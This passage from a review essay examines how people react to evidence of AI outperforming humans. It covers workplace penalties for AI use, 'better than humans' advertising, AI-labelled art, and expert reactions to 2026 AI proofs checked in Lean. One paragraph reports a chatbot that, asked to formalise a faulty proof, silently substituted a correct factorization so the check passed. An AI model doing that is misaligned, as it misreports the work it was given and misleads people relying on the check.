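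Other experiments have found similar penalties. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, report four with 4,439 participants, who expected people who used AI at work to be judged more harshly and judged them more harshly themselves. In one, described by Dolan (2025) in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users lazier and less competent than either of the other groups, so the penalty was not simply for needing help. Patients may react the same way. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people rated family doctors less warm and less competent if their advertisements said they used AI.

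The penalty can also be financial. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Penalization Effect*, asked 303 people what they would pay a graphic designer for an hour's work on an advertisement. The average offer was $33 if the designer was going to use AI and $47 otherwise. In another of their 11 studies, four years of working together did not shrink the gap, which fits the failure of Almog's reassurance. Participants thought AI users deserved less credit, a judgment about fairness that does not imply the work was worse.

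In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) let 491 British participants spend their own money to reduce the bonuses of people who had counted symbols in pictures. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of those who had used AI for every picture. They also punished people who reported using no AI more than people who they knew had used none.

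These penalties depend heavily on who is judging. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code, and they rated its author 9% less competent when they believed the author had used AI. According to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), this penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who did not use AI themselves. Butler and colleagues tested 447 engineers at Microsoft, 98% of whom used AI to write code. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how competent they thought an author was, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one. Some may have overlooked the disclosure, which appeared in a short note beside the code. The engineers did give lower ratings to identical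 code when its author had a junior title.

Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 961 American office workers. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI for an important project, but those whose teams celebrated AI hardly considered such a colleague lazier. Atlassian sells workplace software. It also did not assign people to teams at random, so AI enthusiasts may have chosen to work together.

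If workers hold back from using AI because they worry about their image, being seen using it should deter them much less in workplaces like Microsoft's, where they have little to fear from colleagues. Fear of judgment can also push people towards AI. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that employees who expect others to doubt their ability because of their race, gender or disability may turn to AI as a private helper that will not judge them. For these employees, the threat to identity would come from other people, and using AI would be a way to relieve it.

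## Members of the public told that AI is better than humans

Companies sometimes tell the public that their AI is better than a person. The San Francisco startup Artisan AI advertised an automated worker called Ava with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Experiments that present such claims are the closest test of how ordinary people react to being outperformed. Most participants' professional standing is not at stake, so any threat to their identity comes mainly from what the claim implies about humans in general.

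Researchers have measured the reaction by asking participants how capable they think AI is, how much they like a product or painting, or whether they would buy it. Only a lower opinion of AI's ability can count as resistance to evidence.

### Products advertised as better than humans

The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* summarises four experiments on such advertising. Describing AI as better than humans made people see it as a threat to humanity, which lowered their ratings of the brand and made them more likely to boycott it. People already anxious about AI reacted most strongly, while those with little anxiety were neutral.

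Brand ratings and boycott intentions measure whether people like a company and are willing to buy from it, so they don't show that anyone doubted the claim. If anything, a person who thinks AI will displace humans has more reason to boycott its maker than one who thinks the advertisement is nonsense. A slogan like Artisan's can also offend people who feel no threat, because it seems contemptuous of workers.

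The researchers also tested adding a message to the claim to make AI seem less threatening. The summary advises companies to stress that AI is not conscious and that its advantages are limited to particular tasks, and reports that this improves consumers' opinions and reduces negative online reviews. An identity account predicts this, since the message leaves people with something that AI lacks. But the message also narrows the claim from "better than humans" to, for example, "better than humans at scheduling", and people may object less because the narrower claim is weaker.

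*Complement or substitute?* (2024) similarly reports four studies in which seeing AI as a substitute for people led consumers to resist it. Perceived threat was a likely cause. In a related advertising study, this view of AI no longer had a harmful effect after self-affirmation. Consumer resistance, however, is closer to willingness to buy than to belief about AI's ability.

Willingness to buy is an especially poor guide to what people believe. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes a study by Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu, who found that the term made people less willing to buy. Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that much of consumers' anxiety comes from a threat to identity, but the study linked weaker purchase intentions to lower emotional trust. Trust and purchase intentions were both lower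 for riskier products such as cars. A buyer may reasonably want more proof before trusting AI in a car than in a washing machine. But in an experiment with a real brand, described by the University of South Carolina, mentioning AI made people more willing to buy.

Threat could still affect belief indirectly, by making people distrust whoever makes the claim. *How AI-induced existential threats affect consumer skepticism toward corporate marketing communications* reports a survey and four experiments in the hotel and travel industry. Existential threat from AI made consumers more sceptical of corporate marketing, which in this industry includes hotels' accounts of their social responsibility. If a threatened reader distrusts companies in general, she will discount a company's claim that its AI outperforms people. Because the threat would have caused her distrust, treating distrust as a rival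 explanation would hide the threat's effect.

### Zero-sum beliefs and competence denial

The most direct evidence that threat makes people doubt AI's ability is in *Defending Human Identity*, a poster that Jiaqian Wang of the National University of Singapore presented at the Association for Psychological Science's convention in Barcelona in May 2026. In ten studies, Wang found that zero-sum beliefs (here, that whatever AI gains, humans lose) made AI seem more threatening to human identity and so led people to avoid it. Threatened people denied that AI was competent and refused to identify with it.

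The effect was stronger when AI was superior and for tasks that humans and AI share. It was weaker for dangerous tasks. This makes sense if the motive is to protect human worth, because few people's pride in being human depends on being better than a robot at clearing landmines.

Of all these results, the denial of AI's competence comes closest to resistance to evidence. The finding about superiority seems to contradict the meta-analysis of 163 studies, in which people preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans. Both findings could be right if AI's superiority attracts most people but puts off those who see AI as a rival.

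It is hard to say how much weight the studies deserve, because the public abstract is two sentences long and gives no sample sizes, effect sizes or question wording. Their weight depends mostly on whether participants saw figures for AI's performance and on how Wang changed their zero-sum beliefs. If participants with strong and weak zero-sum beliefs saw the same figures, a difference in their ratings of AI's ability would be good evidence of discounting, but if they saw no figures, the ratings would show only what they already thought. An article saying that AI companies profit at the public's expense, for example, would make readers feel threatened, but it would also give them a reason to distrust what those companies say.

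*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of AI lie detection, found that beliefs about AI's ability can change little even when its accuracy varies. Participants rated whether AI performs worse than the average human. The average rating was 6.67 in the low-accuracy condition and 6.06 in the high-accuracy condition, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' belief that their own judgments were better than the AI's differed by about as much between conditions. Those who held that belief more strongly also departed further from the AI's predictions (correlation of 0.34).

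The difference may have been small because people took pride in their ability to read others, or because they reasonably doubted that any machine can detect lies. The correlation is just as ambiguous, since people may have ignored the AI because they thought they were better than it, or decided they were better after disagreeing with it.

### Accepting the result but changing what counts

People can also protect human distinctiveness by changing their view of what matters about being human, without disputing what a machine can do. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in this when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was beating the world's best players. They told Simmons (*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, 2023) that people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do.

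Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI shared, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and having relationships. They first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, though the gap was small for the shared attributes. The shared attributes included "doing computations", at which machines had surpassed people decades earlier. Rating humans higher on that looks like competence denial, although some respondents may have taken "capable" to mean understanding a calculation as well as getting it right.

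In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that distinguish humans from AI. They did not give lower ratings to the attributes humans share with AI, although the researchers had expected them to. Just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Santoro and Monin wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that their four experiments had nearly 5,000 participants in total.

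These ratings show what people value in human beings. They do not measure beliefs about AI's ability, liking for AI or willingness to buy it, and a reader could accept every claim in the article and still give the same ratings. The shift may not be defensive. Someone who thinks of birds mainly as animals that fly will pay more attention to feathers after learning about bats. Similarly, a person who learns that machines use language may conclude that humour and relationships now distinguish humans better.

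Monin also noticed people responding to each advance by saying that it was only mimicry and pattern matching, not real intelligence. This response changes the standard for having an ability, rather than which abilities matter. Someone who says "logic was never the important part" has conceded that the machine can reason, while someone who says "that isn't really logic" has not, and may be finding another way to deny its competence. The second reply can still be a serious argument, because a program that gets correct answers by an unreliable shortcut will fail when the shortcut does. It is defensive only if the speaker would not apply the same standard to a person.

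Steele's theory suggests that people might accept the evidence more easily if they valued other human traits more highly. Someone who responds to reading about AI by valuing love more and logic less is affirming humanity in roughly the way the radiologist affirms herself by writing about her children. An experiment could test this by having people rate the distinctive human traits before they judge a study of AI's ability.

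Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. The two researchers point out that people who now use such systems routinely may no longer feel threatened by advances in AI, and that some traits that seemed distinctively human then may come to seem shared with AI.

### Robots and the value of agency

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, found that people placed less value on an ability that machines had acquired. They studied agency, the capacity to think and act, which they measured with seven abilities such as planning, communication and thought. In their first experiment, some of the 240 Chinese participants read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and a third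 group read nothing. Participants rated how much agency robots have, then rated each ability on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

| What participants read | Robots' agency (1 to 7) | Importance of agency for humans versus robots (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have high agency | 5.18 | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 4.41 | 5.01 |
| Robots have low agency | 3.06 | 5.20 |

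The middle column shows how capable people believed robots were. People who read that robots were highly capable rated them 0.77 points higher than people who read nothing, which is evidence against wholesale denial. People who read that robots had little agency rated them 1.35 points lower. Defensive readers would show this imbalance, because they would more readily accept news that flatters humans. But the imbalance could also arise because the group that read nothing already rated robots above the midpoint, which left less room to move up, and because a vacuum cleaner is a vivid example of a robot with little agency.

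The question behind the last column asked participants to compare humans with robots, which may explain why they seem to give up on agency as a mark of humanity. A participant who learned that robots can plan might reasonably move planning towards the robots' end of the scale and still think it just as important to people. Santoro and Monin asked only about being human, which may be why the shared traits in their study did not lose value. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the earlier experiments' use of abilities such as computation, which people had long regarded as shared with machines and already rated as unimportant.

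The second experiment, with 350 participants, measured distinctiveness threat, the sense that the line between humans and machines is blurring. This threat averaged 5.10 among those who read about capable robots and 4.09 among the rest. The importance of agency was again lower in the first group (4.85 against 5.27), but the importance of experience, which includes desires and emotions, hardly differed. In the researchers' analysis, distinctiveness threat accounted for about a fifth of the effect on the importance of agency.

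In a third experiment, the researchers tried to vary the threat. All 330 participants read about advances in robots' agency. Half then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to establish that they have agency like ours, and half read that it was not, because the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. The importance of agency was slightly lower in the first group, at 4.63 against 4.84. However, the texts changed the evidence as well as the threat, because they gave opposite answers about whether robots have humanlike agency.

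Comparison with machines does not always raise people's opinion of human qualities. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when autonomous agents had social and emotional abilities, people credited them with humanlike minds and then saw actual people as less human, which led them to treat people worse. When the agents had abilities incompatible with being human, the contrast reduced this effect. So a machine that seems emotional may lower people's view of humanity, which Santoro and Monin's account does not predict.

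### Identical work with an AI label

Researchers have also shown people identical work and varied only who supposedly made it, so a lower rating for the AI version must come from the label. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments of this kind with 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to. The average penalty was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

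An early version of the work, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), had instead found that disclosing the use of AI made no meaningful difference to how people rated creative writing. The later, much larger set of experiments is better evidence, but a single study can easily miss a penalty of this size.

The penalty applied to good writing too. In one experiment, 1,572 people read prizewinning short stories from a magazine competition, and the AI label reduced the stories' appeal just as it had for ChatGPT's stories. Attributing a story to a person who had used AI reduced its appeal as much as attributing it to AI alone. If readers marked the stories down to avoid admitting that a machine had matched a human writer, sharing the credit with a person should have reduced the penalty.

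Raj and colleagues also measured identity threat in two experiments with about 900 participants each. Identity threat did not account for the penalty in either experiment, but perceived authenticity did. This analysis cannot prove what caused the lower ratings, because readers who disliked a story may have called it inauthentic for that reason. Still, these are among the few direct tests of identity threat as an explanation.

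Most of these ratings measure liking, such as how creative, enjoyable or appealing readers found a text. The readers had not seen any evidence that AI writes better than people. Rating a text lower because they believe AI wrote it is also not necessarily an error. A poem about grief may mean more to a reader who believes its author grieved, even if she expects AI to write better verse than most people.

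Identity seems to play a somewhat larger role in experiments on music. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes two experiments, with 50 and 372 participants, in which people heard the same music labeled as made by a human or by AI. The AI label made them appreciate the music less and feel it less intensely, especially if they regarded creativity as uniquely human. The label was also associated with a change in nervous system activity that the researchers interpreted as a response to threat. But people who think only humans can be creative already expect AI music to be worse, so their reaction could reflect that expectation as well as a threat to their identity.

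### Existential threat and the judgment of art

In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the threat stronger. In their first study, 60 Chinese students rated 80 AI-generated paintings. Half the paintings were labelled as made by AI and half were labelled with an invented artist's name. Students rated the "human" paintings higher for creativity, beauty and delicacy and liked them more, by 0.63 to 0.92 standard deviations. Another group, who saw no labels, rated the two sets about equally.

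Another 120 students, in two groups, then compared 40 pairs of paintings. In each pair, one painting was labelled as the work of a company's employees and the other as the work of AI. One group read that the company might buy the AI to help its artists, and the other that it might buy the AI to replace them. The second group chose the AI paintings less often on every question. The groups differed by 1.26 standard deviations in which painting they preferred and by 1.04 in which they thought more creative, both very large effects.

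Zhang and colleagues conclude that a sense of threat increases bias against AI, but the instructions may explain the result more simply. Students in the second group also read that they were about to conduct a user evaluation, and that the company would consider employing fewer artists if the AI performed well. A student who thought the AI's paintings were better could have chosen the others to save the artists' jobs. None of the participants was studying art, so any threat to their own identity was indirect. Some questions concerned quality, but a vote that might put someone out of work is a poor measure of what people believe about AI's ability.

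Another study in the series found that people gave AI more credit if it seemed to work harder. Students read about "SuperPainter", an AI that a company had supposedly spent four years and 500 million yuan developing, and that took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. They rated its paintings as more creative, beautiful and delicate than an ordinary AI's, although they did not like them significantly more. The higher ratings would be surprising if people resented powerful machines, because a system with so much investment behind it should have seemed more threatening than an ordinary one.

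The bias also disappeared when students judged scientific ideas. Labels attributing 60 proposed uses for new materials to AI or to earlier participants made no significant difference to how students rated their novelty and usefulness. For usefulness, the data were about five times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. For novelty, the ratio was less than two, which is weak evidence either way. People take at least as much pride in scientific invention as in illustration, so a general need to defend humanity should have affected judgments of both. People may care more about who made a painting than about who thought of a new use for a material.

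### Whether AI's mistakes reduce the threat

If AI threatens people because it is competent, visible mistakes should reassure them. *When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 138 participants, nearly all of them Italian. Each watched a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop. Two groups saw the same flawless video, but one was told that an AI system had made it and the other that a professional video maker had. A third group saw an AI video in which the ball passed impossibly through the rim, and a fourth saw a human video that was blurry and shaky.

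Participants then rated statements, including one that advances in AI threaten human uniqueness. On a scale from 1 to 7, identity threat averaged 4.20 among those who thought they had watched AI's work and 3.53 among those who did not. Negative emotions were also higher in the first group, at 2.65 compared with 1.88. Seeing mistakes made no significant difference to either measure. People who saw AI get a simple shot wrong seem to have felt about as threatened as those who saw it get the shot right.

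That is weak evidence that mistakes have no effect. A study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the AI label's effect on identity threat was roughly that large. The mistakes were also hard to compare, because the AI video broke the laws of physics while the human one was badly filmed. Some viewers may still have been impressed that a machine could invent a nearly convincing basketball shot. The threat questions were about AI in general, and one failed clip gives people little reason to change their minds about the whole technology.

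The study measured emotions, perceived threat and willingness to use AI, but not beliefs about AI's ability. Willingness to use AI was about the same whichever video people saw. People who reported more negative emotions tended to be more anxious about interacting with AI, and more anxious people were less willing to use it. Once the researchers accounted for that anxiety, identity threat did not predict willingness.

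## Mathematicians, computer scientists and game players facing results they can check

In most of the cases so far, people had some good reason to doubt that the machine was better. Such doubt is harder to defend in chess and Go, where the score shows who won, and in mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The researchers who wrote publicly about these results mostly accepted them within days, but argued about who deserved the credit and what a proof is worth if nobody understands it.

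### Chess and Go

In 1988 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, said that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Later that year, the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. Kasparov suspected that a human player had secretly helped the machine in the second game, and he demanded its records. Spectators could not rule this out, because IBM owned the machine and did not hand over the records at once. But the suspicion also spared Kasparov from concluding that a machine had outplayed him. Twenty years later, after analysing the games with modern programs, he said that he had come to respect Deep Blue's makers more and to think less of his own play.

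By then the evidence was much easier to check. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that ordinary people could not buy a grandmaster-strength program in 1997, but can now download one for free that beats the world champion. Players also started working with computers early. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both sides consulted them during the games.

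Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, expected to win at least four of his five games against Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016, but he lost four. After the third loss, he said that the defeat was his own and not humanity's, accepting the threat to his own competence but playing down the threat to the species. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, said that AlphaGo could not beat him, but lost to it 3–0 the following year. Professionals soon began copying its openings. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later analysed 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021, and found that players' decisions improved after programs surpassed them. Lee fully accepted the evidence and retired in 2019, explaining that even the best human player now faced an opponent that nobody could defeat.

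### Three results from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations can "blow up", or predict an infinite speed at some point. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the equations can blow up, at least when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for roughly 88 hours.

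The second result concerns a type of theory that the physicists Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) recounts its history. One theory of this type describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that its quantum form makes mathematical sense. In October, OpenAI released a proof, which solves half of another Millennium problem. The other half, whether the theory's lightest particle must have mass, was still open in late November.

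The third result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that involve three variables each. The task is to find out whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than 0. In late October OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a proof that this is false. In OpenAI's method, the exponent grows roughly as

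n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

As n increases, this exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn whatever c is. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and no other constants, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the method amounts to trying every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Szeider did not dispute the proof, and showing that a result has no practical use does not deny that it is true.

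### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

All three results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument. Scientific American reported that the check "all but guarantees" that the Navier–Stokes result is correct.

Such a check changes the earlier calculation about reasonable doubt, in which one favourable report moved a distrustful reader from 10% to only 17%. Suppose that a false theorem has just one chance in a thousand of passing the check. The same reader would then reach

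(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 0.09 ÷ 0.0909, or about 99%.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the reader's opinion of OpenAI hardly matters now, because anyone can rerun the check. Someone who still rejects the theorem needs an unusual reason, so honest distrust is easier to tell apart from wishful thinking.

Some reasons for doubt are legitimate. Gasarch's main worry is that whoever translates a theorem into Lean may get it wrong, so that the computer verifies a different theorem from the one intended. People can settle this by reading the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. Szeider did so for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found the statement correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper.

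The written proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this happens with a school-level example. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot used the correct one, and its code passed the check. Anyone who knew only that the code had passed might think the original argument was sound.

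Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. To bound a certain function, the paper uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean code uses five. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they argue that the paper's explanation still needs ordinary review.

Someone can accept every checked theorem and still have honest doubts that machines are better mathematicians than people, because that also depends on how much the machine relied on human ideas, how many other problems it failed to solve and what the effort cost. OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar attempt on Navier–Stokes.

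### From doubt to acceptance

Researchers had good reason to be sceptical before these results. At a meeting in 2025, leading mathematicians tested an OpenAI model whose answers sounded like a real mathematician's. Ken Ono, who was there, acknowledged that the answers might be convincing but wrong, and Terence Tao told Live Science that AI was much better at sounding right than at being right. Others already expected rapid change. In January 2025 a speaker at a large mathematics conference showed a slide suggesting that the techniques that had succeeded in chess would also work for proofs. The slide's last line, "Our days are numbered", became the title of a 2025 post on Computational Complexity, the blog that Gasarch writes with Lance Fortnow.

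Even well-informed people expected major proofs to come later than they did. In January 2026, Gasarch thought a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, was 10 to 20 years away. OpenAI released one that October. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a dinner companion asked him in November whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off. He advised against being sure of such things, and woke the next morning to news of the proof. Underestimating AI in this way need not be defensive. Gasarch had also been wrong about human mathematicians when he expected in 2006 that they would prove the conjecture by 2011.

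When the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, specialists tried to understand why. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, agreed to help verify and study its refutation. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not checked the proof but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". He also noted that Gasarch had just published a book on the many results that depend on the hypothesis. A month later, Cook reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

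These reactions are informative because the refutation removed an assumption that many researchers had built their work on. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a weaker test because it also vindicated Dana Moshkovitz, who had always believed the conjecture was true when many colleagues doubted it. She had worked toward proving it for most of her career and lost a central ambition when AI proved it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that Moshkovitz, his wife, started reading the proof that night. She complained that it was "horribly written", called its central construction "alien craziness", and concluded that there was a lot to learn from it.

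The most direct confrontation was in physics. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague asked other physicists for unpublished results, so that no AI could have memorised the answers. A leading expert would need about a day for each problem. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 60% of the problems in September, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. The organisers then gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked it to find its mistakes, but it replied that the humans were wrong. The Chinese science outlet 果壳 reports in *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) ("Mathematics has fallen to AI. How long can physics hold out?") that the organisers rechecked the solutions, found subtle errors in several and raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50.

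Here a machine identified mistakes in experts' own research, and the experts conceded because they could check its findings. Raju felt a mixture of shock, excitement and fear, and slept badly for several nights. This is only one case, and the physicists had volunteered to test AI, so they may have been more open-minded than most. But it shows that a person can feel strongly threatened without discounting the evidence.

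### Disputes over credit, and grief

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on a problem closely related to OpenAI's, using a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Buckmaster said almost nobody else was using it, and questioned how OpenAI had reached the same approach so quickly. OpenAI had started its attempt on 1 September after hearing rumours of other people's progress. The company denied that its staff or agents had seen the two mathematicians' work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to leave Alpöge off a paper, which the researcher denied.

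The physicist David Gross chairs the Yang-Mills Working Group, which is studying what the second result means for physics. In November a committee of five outside experts, including Gross, accepted the proof but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

Neither dispute involves denying the result, since few people would fight over the credit for a proof they thought was false. Credit does affect how much a result shows about machines, because the AI achieved less if people supplied the decisive idea. A mathematician may find it comforting to believe that people did, but others can investigate whether that is true.

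Grief is even further from denial, since people who had persuaded themselves that the results were wrong or trivial would have had little to grieve over. A mathematician quoted by Plus Magazine ignored the scandal and took "a moment to mourn the equations". In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026), the probabilist Olle Häggström listed some of the problems that AI had solved in a field where he had tried and failed decades earlier. In late November, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved another long-standing conjecture, Aaronson admitted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he had been drinking, then explained the new theorem and compared the two proofs.

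### New rules for conferences and jobs

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers feared that they would receive many mediocre papers, and that some speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions. For 2027 the organisers guessed 1,200 to 1,600, and the public list shows 1,665.

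Under the new rules, each author may appear on at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. An author must also record a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The rules are based on the assumption that AI's proofs will often be correct and important, which suggests that the organisers are not trying to deny what it can do.

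The video rule does put understanding ahead of proof in one respect, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), supports the video as a way to check that at least one author understands the paper, but worries that it will hurt non-native English speakers. Gasarch, in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026), asks why authors must disclose their use of AI if the answer will not affect the decision.

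However, Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects people to word these disclosure statements carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once departments use them to judge job candidates. They would then resemble the Upwork workers who relied less on AI when an evaluator could see it, except that mathematicians can hide their reliance and still benefit from it. Fortnow recommends a proposal by a group of theory faculty for two changes to hiring. Departments should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any number of earlier ones, and they should test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them, for example by asking for a talk at the blackboard.

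### Which objections are defensive

Omer Reingold, a theoretical computer scientist at Stanford, thinks some senior colleagues are protecting themselves. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026), written after the Navier–Stokes proof, he said the field had stopped denying that AI can do real mathematics and moved on to anger, bargaining and depression. He calls bargaining "a close cousin of denial", and by it he means hoping that work can stay much the same with a few adjustments, such as new publication rules. He also warned colleagues not to "pretend that proving theorems was never the point". Mathematicians who now say that only understanding ever mattered may be redefining their profession, much as members of the public redefined being human after reading about AI.

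But mathematicians valued understanding long before AI could prove anything. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) recalls how Fortnow, as a new graduate student in 1985, spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow had none. Huiberts explains in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that hiring committees and research funders in several European countries already judge candidates by a few papers. Understanding is also useful, because researchers who know why a theorem is true can use the idea elsewhere. Tao fears, as Stuff reports, that companies will use AI to extract solutions in ways that weaken this broader understanding. He also told his followers that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough for a company to overtake them. Less sharing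 would harm mathematics even if no mathematician's pride were at stake.

One test of whether a standard is a principle or a defence is whether people apply it to each other. Fortnow thinks some complaints about OpenAI's badly written papers fail this test, because early versions of human proofs were often hard to read too. He admits he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs and trusted their authors. But he could trust them partly because they and other experts could explain the work. Hardly anyone had understood the proofs in OpenAI's October papers when they were released, so the poor writing was a bigger problem.

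One reaction that is harder to defend came from the Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned OpenAI's release of several hundred results in October, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that open problems are there for anyone to solve, and that the objection served mathematicians' careers without showing any benefit to the public. Even this group did not dispute that the results were correct, so it may have been protecting income or influence as much as identity.

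The nearest thing to competence denial came from a commenter on Aaronson's blog, whom Gasarch quotes. The commenter suggested that if a "pattern-interpolating autocomplete" could produce a theorem so easily, the work had perhaps never needed much creativity, but said that their own field, algebraic geometry, was "mercifully" different. Clinicians reasoned similarly when they said that the studies of formulas did not apply to them. The comment may have been a joke, and one anonymous remark is poor evidence about a profession. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind made a more careful claim of the same kind at a meeting earlier in 2026. Speaking for himself, he said that asking good questions was, "at least so far, 100% our domain", according to Physics World. That wording leaves him room to change his mind, and Reingold expects that mathematicians may have to, since AI may eventually surpass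 them at conceptual work as well.

The hiring statement could support either view. A preference for quality over quantity would not by itself explain why it limits only papers written after July 2026. The cut-off favours people who built their reputations before AI could do the work. It also makes sense because a proof from 2020 is better evidence of its author's ability than a proof that a machine might have found.

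These accounts come from people who chose to write or speak publicly, many of them with secure jobs. Their reputations also gave them a reason to accept the results, since a mathematician who rejected a checked proof without finding an error would look foolish. Doubts may have been more common in private. No experiment appears to have varied the threat to researchers in these fields, but a simple one could start by giving them the same machine-checked proof and attributing it at random to a colleague or an AI. Both groups would know that the theorem was true, so if those told that an AI wrote the proof rated it as less clear or the theorem as less important, doubts about correctness could not be the reason.

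## The experiments in which self-affirmation made people more open to unwelcome evidence

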